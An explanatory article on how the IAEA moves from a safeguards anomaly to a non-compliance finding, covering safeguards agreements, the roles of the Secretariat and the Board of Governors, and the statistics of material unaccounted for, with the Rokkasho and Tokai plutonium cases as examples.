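# How the IAEA Moves from a Safeguards Anomaly to a Non-Compliance Finding, and What an AI Treaty Body Could Learn from It

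## Who checks, who judges and who enforces in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, set up in 1957 to promote the civilian use of nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses it for weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use inspections, measurements, cameras, seals and analysis to test what states tell the agency about their nuclear material. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected almost 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals.

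When a result does not match what a state has declared, the IAEA has to move from a technical anomaly to a formal judgement about a government. Its founders split that task between officials, who establish the facts, and states, which vote. A body verifying a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would face a similar task.

### What states have promised

Safeguards are older than the IAEA. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards on atomic energy, but conceded in the same declaration that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe how countries that exported reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to confirm that buyers were using them peacefully,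 and how the IAEA gradually took over this work. It started in 1959 with a research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. These early arrangements covered only particular supplied items, so a state could have other nuclear material that no inspector saw.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires much more. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. These other parties keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but must accept IAEA safeguards on it. Much of the equipment and material used for nuclear energy can also be used for weapons. A plant that makes fuel for power stations,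 for example, can also make material for a bomb, so its existence does not show whether a state is seeking a weapon.

A state meets its duty to accept safeguards by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements are modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The state keeps accounts of this material and reports them to the IAEA, which verifies them with independent measurements and observations. The aim is to detect diversion, which means turning nuclear material from peaceful use to nuclear weapons or to purposes unknown. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, the IAEA does not have to show where missing material went.

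The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 also protected the inspected state. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must keep commercial secrets and must avoid undue interference in the running of plants. If a state objects to an inspector, the IAEA has to propose another, although repeated refusals can bring the matter before the agency's governing board. Ore still in the mine or the mill falls outside the safeguards procedures. Material in a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, may also fall outside them for a time.

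### Correctness and completeness

An inspector can count the fuel rods in a declared store, measure some of them and compare the results with the state's records. This tests correctness, meaning whether what the state has declared is true. Completeness, meaning whether the state has left anything out, is harder to test because no number of visits to declared sites can establish that there are no undeclared ones.

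The IAEA has to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of the state's nuclear material, declared or not. For about two decades, however, inspectors concentrated on declared sites. That changed in the early 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, most notably Iraq. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the response, a programme begun in 1993 to strengthen the agency's ability to check completeness. Some of the programme's measures fitted within the existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, so the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in 1997.

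An Additional Protocol is a further agreement that a state may accept or decline. It gives the IAEA more information and wider access, covering sites from uranium mines to nuclear waste as well as research that involves no nuclear material. Where a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can try to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state, not just the declared material, remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

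According to the IAEA's figures for 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of these also had Additional Protocols, but the agency drew the broader conclusion for only 75. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the agency reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without a protocol. The IAEA therefore offers no assurance that declarations are complete for more than half of the states with comprehensive agreements. This is not an accusation against them, since a state may lack a protocol or the agency may not have finished its evaluation.

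Some states are outside the comprehensive safeguards system. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer some of their civilian plants for inspection.

In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, counts eight states that fell short of their safeguards obligations. None had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it looks, because the cases of Iraq, Romania and North Korea reached the Board before 1997, when the protocol did not yet exist, and a government with something to hide has a reason not to sign one.

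### How much material counts

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA calls the product low enriched if that share is below 20% and highly enriched if it is 20% or more.

To plan its inspections the IAEA needs to know how large a loss it must be able to catch. It uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's glossary gives these values:

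| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

For highly enriched uranium, the figure refers to the weight of the uranium-235, not of all the uranium. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235; at 90%, about 28 kg does. The values include an allowance for losses during conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The state's agreement also covers smaller amounts, so the state is not free to divert less than these values. The IAEA pairs the values with timeliness goals, the periods within which it aims to detect the loss of such an amount.

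### The division of labour

The Secretariat establishes the facts. It consists of the Director General and the staff, including the inspectors and analysts of the Department of Safeguards. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Board of Governors has authority over the Director General, whom it appoints for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members. The Secretariat is therefore independent of any single state, but it answers to the Board, whose member states judge its reports.

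Under the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. In practice, Heinonen writes, safeguards staff work in drafting teams with the Secretariat's lawyers and policy officials, and governments receive technical briefings before the Board meets. The inspectors' finding reaches the Board as a report of the Director General.

The Board of Governors makes the judgement. It has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The Board usually meets five times a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's primer *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*. Each member has one vote. At least two-thirds of the members, or 24 states, must be present, and a simple majority of those voting normally decides.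 Only a few subjects, such as the size of the budget, require a two-thirds majority.

Governments cast these votes, each with its own alliances and interests, and the Board's membership changes. Elected members serve for two years, and half leave every year. In September 2026 the General Conference chose eleven new members, including Angola, Brazil, Kuwait and Sweden, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a case that lasts five years, many of the states that vote at the end will not have been on the Board at the beginning.

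The accused state has a right to be heard but little chance of an appeal. It can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply its agreement, and it can take part in the discussion. Many disputes over the agreement can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, but INFCIRC/153 excludes disputes over a Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, so that finding is final.

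As Heinonen points out, the IAEA is not an organ of the NPT and cannot rule on whether a state has kept the treaty as a whole. Its Board decides only whether that state has kept its safeguards agreement. A finding of non-compliance may concern nuclear material that a state was hiding for a weapon, but it may also concern obstruction of inspectors or a failure to report.

The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and recommend that the General Conference suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. The Statute's drafters had in mind states that received nuclear help through the agency. A state that mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges to enrich it has little to lose from these measures.

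The UN Security Council is responsible for compelling states to comply. The Board reports non-compliance to the Council and to the UN General Assembly, a step known as referral, although lawyers dispute how much discretion the Board has over when to do so. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can then impose sanctions or, as Carlson and colleagues note, order military intervention. It can also take no action, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. Those members are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

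### The path from observation to referral

In outline, a case that runs its full course goes through seven steps:

1. An inspector or analyst notices something that does not match the state's declarations, such as a wrong figure in the books, a uranium particle in a dust sample or an unfamiliar building in a satellite image.
2. The Department of Safeguards checks the observation against its other information. If the inconsistency is readily explained and corrected, it is a discrepancy. If it could indicate diversion or misuse, or stops the IAEA from drawing its conclusion, it is an anomaly.
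3. The Secretariat puts its question to the state, which has an opportunity to explain.
4. If the explanation does not settle the matter, inspectors take samples or seek access to the places concerned. The results may raise new questions for the state.
5. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors.
6. The Board decides by vote whether the state is in non-compliance. If it finds that it is, it calls on the state to put matters right without delay.
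7. The Board refers the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The significant quantity is used in the second step as well as in planning. According to Heinonen, a discrepancy involving that much material counts as a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General.

The Statute does not cover most of the first four steps, which are based on the safeguards agreements and the Secretariat's working practice. Its provisions apply from the point where inspectors report non-compliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, which analyses that part of the process, notes that the Board can take its final steps together or one after another. With Iran, the Board took them separately. It made its finding in June 2025 and the referral in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026).

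Very few safeguards cases end in a finding of non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six up to that year. Heinonen's eight cases also include South Korea and Egypt, whose undeclared experiments came before the Board but ended without a referral.

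## How the Secretariat evaluates a state and follows up anomalies

A case stays inside the Department of Safeguards from an inspector's first observation until the Director General reports to the Board. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the Secretariat's procedure for this stage. The Director General sent the document to the Board after member states asked for more explanation. The account is detailed, but it is the Secretariat's own, and outsiders cannot compare it with the evaluations of particular states, which are internal.

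### The state evaluation group

The department has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer from one of the department's operations divisions leads the group, and the other members know the kinds of plants and processes the state uses. The group also draws up the yearly plan for safeguards work in the state. It can change the plan during the year, so members who find a gap in their information can arrange for inspectors to look into it.

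Most of the information the IAEA uses to evaluate a state comes from the state itself and from the agency's own inspections, cameras and laboratory analyses. The rest includes scientific papers, trade data, reports from other governments and commercial satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of these images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Accounting records make up most of the information by volume. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year, compared with about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols.

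Specialists check each item before the group relies on it. They match one plant's report of a shipment with the receiving plant's report, even if the plants are in different countries. When two states do nuclear research together, the specialists compare what each has declared about it. They also use records unrelated to safeguards. For example, some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff can compare the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres with the depleted uranium that a state reports. For a published article, they consider whether the source is credible, the science is sound and the subject is relevant to safeguards, and they drop the article if it is not relevant.

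The group then checks all of this information for conflicts with the state's declarations. The IAEA says such checks have in a number of cases uncovered material and activities that states should have declared.

### Discrepancies, questions, inconsistencies and anomalies

In its glossary the IAEA uses the term "safeguards implementation issue" for anything that staff need to clarify or follow up. The 2014 document has several examples of issues that the Secretariat would raise with a state:

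- A report of changes in a plant's inventory contains an arithmetical or clerical error.
- The form describing a plant's design is incomplete.
- A satellite image of a declared site shows a building that is missing from the state's site map.
- A scientific paper describes research with nuclear material that does not appear in the state's inventory reports.
- An inspector's measurement of an item does not match what the state has declared for it.
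- An environmental sample contains traces that do not fit the declared material or activities.
- Inspectors visiting a site find research that the state should have declared under its Additional Protocol.

A discrepancy is a mismatch in the accounts, whether within a plant operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of these and the evidence from inspectors, cameras or seals. Arithmetical errors and unexpected measurements are both discrepancies, and a corrected figure may be enough to resolve them. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the IAEA may have to conclude that declared material is missing.

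The Secretariat uses the words "question" and "inconsistency" more loosely than "anomaly". The incomplete design form raises a question because the agency lacks information it needs. The building on the satellite image is an inconsistency because two sources of information about the same site conflict. Neither is an anomaly yet.

Some events are possible anomalies from the start. The glossary's examples include a state denying inspectors access they are allowed under its agreement, an unreported change to a plant's design and evidence of tampering with the agency's cameras or seals. An ordinary question or inconsistency also becomes a possible anomaly if follow-up fails to resolve it. Failure to meet a safeguards objective in a state counts too, whatever the reason, so a war that keeps inspectors away from a plant could produce a possible anomaly, as could the theft of material. The term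 does not imply that the state has done anything wrong, and the IAEA gives its glossary definitions no legal force.

### The order of follow-up

*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a mid-1980s report from a US government laboratory, assumes that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. The procedure for resolving them was meant to identify the significant ones. The IAEA was then introducing quality checks on its own inspections, because an inspector's mistake can look like a mistake or deception by the state.

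The Secretariat still looks for its own errors first. If an environmental sample contains unexpected particles, staff check whether somebody mislabelled the sample, the laboratory made an error or the particles came from somewhere else (cross-contamination). Before entering a site, inspectors wipe their own hands and clothing and keep the cloth as a check sample, so that analysts can later test whether the team brought the particles in.

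If the result stands, the Secretariat contacts the state, often informally by telephone, by email or in conversation during an inspection. For a more serious matter, it can send a letter asking for clarification. It can also send inspectors, either on an inspection under the safeguards agreement or, where the state has an Additional Protocol, on a short-notice visit known as complementary access.

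The IAEA presents the letter, the inspection and complementary access as options, not as a fixed sequence. It commits to approaching the state first only when it is following up information from third parties, such as another government's intelligence. It says follow-up resolves most concerns of this kind, but gives no figures.

For the building missing from the site map, the group would first confirm that the image and the map disagreed. The Secretariat would then ask the state what the building was. The state might reply that it was a new warehouse and send a corrected map. If the reply left doubts, inspectors could visit, look around and take samples. If their findings matched the explanation, the issue would end there. If they found something else, or the state kept them out, the group would have a possible anomaly.

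This order protects a state from accusations based on a laboratory's mistake. But a government with something to hide learns from the letter which site has attracted attention, and has time to prepare for a visit. The Secretariat's account of follow-up gives no deadline for the state's reply.

Unresolved anomalies can affect a state long before any Board vote. The group considers their number and type when it plans its work in the state, and they can prevent the Secretariat from drawing its yearly conclusion.

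### From the group's report to the Board

The group sets out its findings in a state evaluation report and recommends a conclusion about the state. Colleagues in the operations division review the report, and the division's director must approve it. It then goes to a departmental committee and its subcommittee, while a separate section in the department head's office checks its quality. The committee recommends conclusions to the Director General, who reports the findings and conclusions for all states to the Board in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

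The Board discusses this report, takes note of it and authorises publication of a shorter Safeguards Statement. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, explains in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that by "taking note" the Board acknowledges the information without approving or rejecting it.

Several people can therefore catch a weak argument or a missed explanation before the agency issues a conclusion. All of them work for the Secretariat, although auditors from outside the department periodically examine its processes. The state receives formal statements about the agency's activities on its territory and the conclusions the agency draws from them, but not the evaluation report.

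The yearly cycle is slow. The Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, about seventeen months after that year began. The Secretariat does not have to wait for the yearly report when a matter is urgent. If it receives credible indications of work related to nuclear weapons in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it follows them up and informs the Board.

### What the conclusions assert

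The Secretariat can draw a conclusion about a state only if it has done enough verification there and evaluated all the relevant information available to it. It must also have addressed the anomalies, questions and inconsistencies that it found, and must have found no indication that, in its judgement, amounts to a safeguards concern. What it can then assert depends on the state's agreements. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, a page on the agency's website, sets out the possible forms:

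| Agreements in force | What the Secretariat must have found | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, all evaluations complete | No indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation of undeclared material and activities unfinished | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
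| Comprehensive agreement only | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering specified items | No indication of diversion of the material or misuse of the items | The safeguarded material and items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | No indication of undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | Material in the selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
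| None | – | No conclusion |

A conclusion about "all" nuclear material covers more than one about "declared" material. If a state runs a secret enrichment plant on uranium it has never reported, it would be false to conclude that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The same conclusion about its declared material would still be true as long as the declared stock is intact.

The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered when the Board discussed the report for 2025, gives the number of states with the broader conclusion as 75, the same as for 2024. The evaluation was still under way for another 63 states with both agreements, up from 61 a year earlier. The latest newcomer was Morocco, which first received the broader conclusion for 2024, according to the IAEA.

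A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union noted that the IAEA was again unable to draw this conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions beyond Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found no indication of a proliferation concern in Ukraine.

The Secretariat draws no conclusion for some states. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The original version also suspended the state's duty to send the agency a first report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The Board revised the text in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version in force in mid-2025. The Secretariat has decided that it can no longer draw conclusions for these states. It also drew no conclusion for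 2025 about the declared material at several Iranian plants, for very different reasons. One can therefore infer little from a missing conclusion without knowing the reason for it.

### The dispute over the analysts' discretion

In the reforms that followed the Iraqi case, the IAEA began to evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant. It produced the first state evaluation report in 1995, and from 2001 it also used these evaluations to decide how much to inspect. Rockwood writes that if the agency was confident that a state had no secret plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, it could cut inspections of an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. The Secretariat came to call this approach the state-level concept.

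The potential savings were considerable. According to the IAEA, the 53 states with inspection plans tailored in this way held 75% of nuclear material under safeguards in 2014 but accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had comprehensive agreements but no Additional Protocol, held 2% of the material and accounted for more than 20% of the budget. The spending on this second group was not necessarily wasteful, since the group included Iran, where the agency had unresolved concerns.

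Under the state-level concept, the IAEA may inspect similar plants differently in different countries, so it has to justify the difference. At the General Conference in 2012, Russia and some other states objected that the concept could lead the IAEA to make political and subjective judgements about states. They wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", and they questioned whether the Secretariat could introduce the concept without the approval of the Board or the General Conference. There were also complaints that officials were making decisions in private. The Russian challenge surprised Rockwood because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement itself.

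Some states went further and disputed the IAEA's right to look for undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement alone. Rockwood answers that INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material, and that its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. The Board also confirmed this authority in decisions about individual states, including South Africa in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, several years before it approved the Additional Protocol. A narrower objection was that the agency may follow up signs of secret work but may not search for them, to which Rockwood replies that the agency is unlikely to find any without looking.

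This is a strong case for the IAEA's authority to verify completeness, but it does not settle the original complaint about how much freedom analysts should have in using that authority.

The Secretariat addressed that complaint in its 2014 document. It promised that the concept would give neither side new rights or duties, that groups using set methods would limit the effect of any one person's bias, and that it would consult each state about its plan. It also limited the characteristics of a state that staff may take into account to six:

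- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use particular safeguards measures in the state
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation
- the agency's experience of safeguards there

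The IAEA describes all six factors as factual and objective. That description is convincing for the type of agreement or the size of a state's nuclear industry, but less so for cooperation. Two officials could agree on how long a state took to answer a letter and still disagree about whether the state was being obstructive.

The Secretariat has since standardised more of the work. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised planning procedure, completed in 2024. The evaluation group first identifies the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared uranium and enriching it in a secret plant. This analysis does not consider whether the state intends to take any of them.

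The group then estimates how long each route would take. It uses standard processing times for a model secret plant, which the Secretariat defined with help from member states' experts. Thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, and the European Commission supported this work. Routes of two years or less are classed as near term, those of between two and five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. Shorter routes, and those that involve more sensitive material such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, receive higher detection goals and therefore more checks. Finally, the group selects the inspections and other measures needed to meet these goals. Its plan goes through several levels of review before the head of the department approves it.

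By mid-2025 the Secretariat had applied the procedure to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits and inspections stayed the same or fell. The IAEA calls the results consistent and reproducible, and common processing times and goals should make it harder to treat two similar states differently.

The procedure governs only how much checking the agency does, and the Secretariat must still judge whether an indication amounts to a safeguards concern. All 45 states also already had the broader conclusion, and the agency is still adapting the method for others. The method would not yet have covered any of Heinonen's eight cases, which all arose in states without an Additional Protocol.

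## Missing material and measurement error

Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so a missing one is a sign that something has gone wrong. But a plant that enriches uranium, makes fuel or extracts plutonium from used fuel handles gas, powder or liquid, which its staff must weigh, sample and analyse. Every measurement contains some error, so the accounts that reach a state evaluation group from such a plant almost never balance. The IAEA therefore has to judge whether a shortfall is larger than measurement error can explain.

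### The material balance

The operator keeps an account for each part of the plant, known as a material balance area. At intervals, usually once a year, staff measure all the nuclear material in the area. This is the physical inventory. The previous physical inventory, adjusted for everything that has since come in or gone out, gives the amount that ought to be there. The difference between the two amounts is material unaccounted for (MUF):

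MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. Its books should show 120 kg. If staff find only 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A negative MUF means that staff found more than the books show.

The IAEA also tracks the shipper/receiver difference, which is the amount the sender states for a consignment minus the amount the receiver measures. If the sender states 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg.

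### Why the balance is rarely zero

Some material stays inside the equipment. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes how powder sticks to surfaces and collects in cracks, corners and pores. This hold-up can grow for years, and staff may have to dismantle the equipment to recover it.

Other material leaves with the waste, which is hard to measure because it is dirty and uneven. At a small German reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, the operator filtered samples of dissolved fuel before analysing them. Ehinger and Johnson report in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009) that the filtering removed undissolved particles of fuel, so the analysis missed any plutonium in them. Such particles passed through the plant and ended up in the waste. Clerical mistakes, theft and diversion can also produce a MUF.

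The IAEA has published standard values for the measurement error it expects when a plant closes its balance. They date from the 1970s and still appear in the IAEA's glossary of 2022:

| Type of plant or store | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
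| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around the true value. About two thirds of results normally fall within one standard deviation of that value, and about 95% within two.

Each of the four terms in the balance has its own error. If these errors are independent, they combine as follows, where σ (sigma) stands for a standard deviation and B, A, R and E for the beginning inventory, additions, removals and ending inventory:

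σ_MUF = √(σ_B² + σ_A² + σ_R² + σ_E²)

Independent errors of 3 kg and 4 kg combine to 5 kg, not 7 kg, because they partly cancel out. Errors with a common cause, such as a badly calibrated scale, do not cancel in this way.

Random error changes from one measurement to the next, whereas systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements. If a plant measures 1,000 batches of 8 kg each, and every measurement has an independent random error of 1%, the error in the total is only about 2.5 kg. If a faulty calibration instead makes every result 1% too high, the total is wrong by 80 kg, and repeating the measurements with the same instrument will not reduce the error.

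### The test for a loss

To test MUF, the IAEA starts by assuming that nothing is missing. If so, MUF values should scatter around zero with standard deviation σ_MUF. The agency sets a threshold, typically at two or three standard deviations, and treats any larger MUF as statistically significant, meaning that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it.

The test can raise a false alarm, when measurement error alone pushes MUF over the threshold, or miss a loss, when material is gone but MUF stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed losses. Reducing both requires better measurements or more data.

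In the 1970s the IAEA's outside advisers on safeguards recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore them or switch off the equipment. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued for accepting more false alarms. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), he pointed out that travellers put up with strict airport screening because the danger is so great.

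A significant MUF does not establish diversion, because the plutonium may be in a pipe, in a waste tank or on the floor under a leak. Material may also be missing even when the MUF is insignificant.

### A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues recount that Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there, used these figures in 2009 to illustrate the problem of measurement error. With a standard deviation of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

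The rest of the example assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that the IAEA knows their standard deviation and that it tests only for a loss, not for a gain. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For a rate of 1% it is about 186 kg. The probability of an alarm then depends on how much is missing:

| Plutonium missing | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
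|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 1.3% |
| 40 kg | 13% | 3% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 132 kg | 50% | 25% |
| 200 kg | 80% | 57% |
| 263 kg | 95% | 83% |

The yearly balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg. Such a loss raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%, so an alarm would be weak evidence that 8 kg was missing. The loss would have to be about 263 kg to have a 95% chance of detection, which is enough for more than 30 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

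This last figure is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations, one to limit false alarms and the other to limit missed losses. The IAEA once used the same rule to calculate the smallest loss it could realistically expect to detect at a plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to calculate a figure of 246 kg for Rokkasho, based on a slightly smaller amount of plutonium. According to Lyman, the IAEA's 1991 criteria no longer mentioned the rule. Lyman thought dropping it could be read as a move towards stricter standards, but also as a way to hide an embarrassing result.

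Better instruments alone are unlikely to reduce measurement error enough to meet the detection goal. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the standard deviation of the measurement error would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium handled. In 2006 Johnson acknowledged that Rokkasho would fall far short of the goal even with an uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8%.

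### Monthly balances

An operator can reduce the uncertainty in each balance by closing the accounts more often, because less material passes through the plant between closings. If the plant in the example closes them every month and the error falls in proportion to the material processed, the standard deviation is about 6.7 kg and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 11 kg. An abrupt loss of 8 kg within one month then has a 33% chance of setting off an alarm that month, compared with 6% under the yearly balance.

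But there are now twelve tests a year, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The IAEA could bring this back to 5% by raising the monthly threshold to about 17.5 kg, but the chance of catching the 8 kg loss in the month it happened would drop to about 8%.

Gradual diversion is even harder to detect. If somebody removes the 8 kg in equal parts over the year, the chance of at least one alarm at the 11 kg threshold is 53%, barely higher than the 46% chance when nothing is missing.

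These monthly figures also assume that measuring the contents of a running plant adds no error, which is optimistic, and that each month's error is independent. Twelve independent errors of 6.7 kg would add up to only about 23 kg over a year, so a yearly error of 80 kg implies that much of it is systematic and recurs every month. The chance of a false alarm in a given year would then be lower than 46%, and analysts might notice a sudden loss by comparing one month with the others. A slow, steady loss would still look much like a calibration error.

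Lyman notes that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators cannot stop for one often. They can instead estimate the contents while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. The older reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, began using it for monthly balances in 1991, after thirteen years of study. Ehinger and Johnson report that it made MUF evaluation more timely, but that inspectors regularly had to interpret the results and follow them up. The operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to set a sound threshold. It also had to estimate the liquid in pipes, pumps and evaporators, and to report the whole inventory at one agreed moment while material was still flowing.

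### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

Japan's Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) opened a plant at Tokai in 1988 to make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. Staff handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed enclosures that protected them from the plutonium. They soon noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium was staying in the boxes.

Specialists knew about the problem. Writing for the operator, Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990) reported in *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF* that a complete clean-out was difficult in practice and that the hold-up was too large for inspectors to neglect. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes a system that the IAEA, the operator and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States developed to measure the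 hold-up from outside the glove box. It counted the neutrons that plutonium gives off as some of its atoms split spontaneously, then converted the count to grams of plutonium.

By 1994 the amount of missing plutonium had reached about 69 kg. Lyman writes that the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. For 69 kg, that is roughly 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity (8 kg). Even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not use these measurements to rule out with 95% confidence that 8 kg had been diverted. The agency wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC resisted.

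The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in May 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed that plutonium dust had built up in 17 glove boxes. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg in each, but three held a total of 43 kg, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) in Nuclear Monitor, an anti-nuclear newsletter that drew on the trade press. The officials said IAEA inspectors had verified the residues in April.

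The Institute called the plutonium unaccounted for. The IAEA replied in a press release of 25 May that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, as a British minister told Parliament the following month (Hansard, 1994). The two statements can be reconciled. The IAEA knew where the plutonium was, but according to Lyman, the instruments could not measure the amount precisely enough to meet the agency's own goal.

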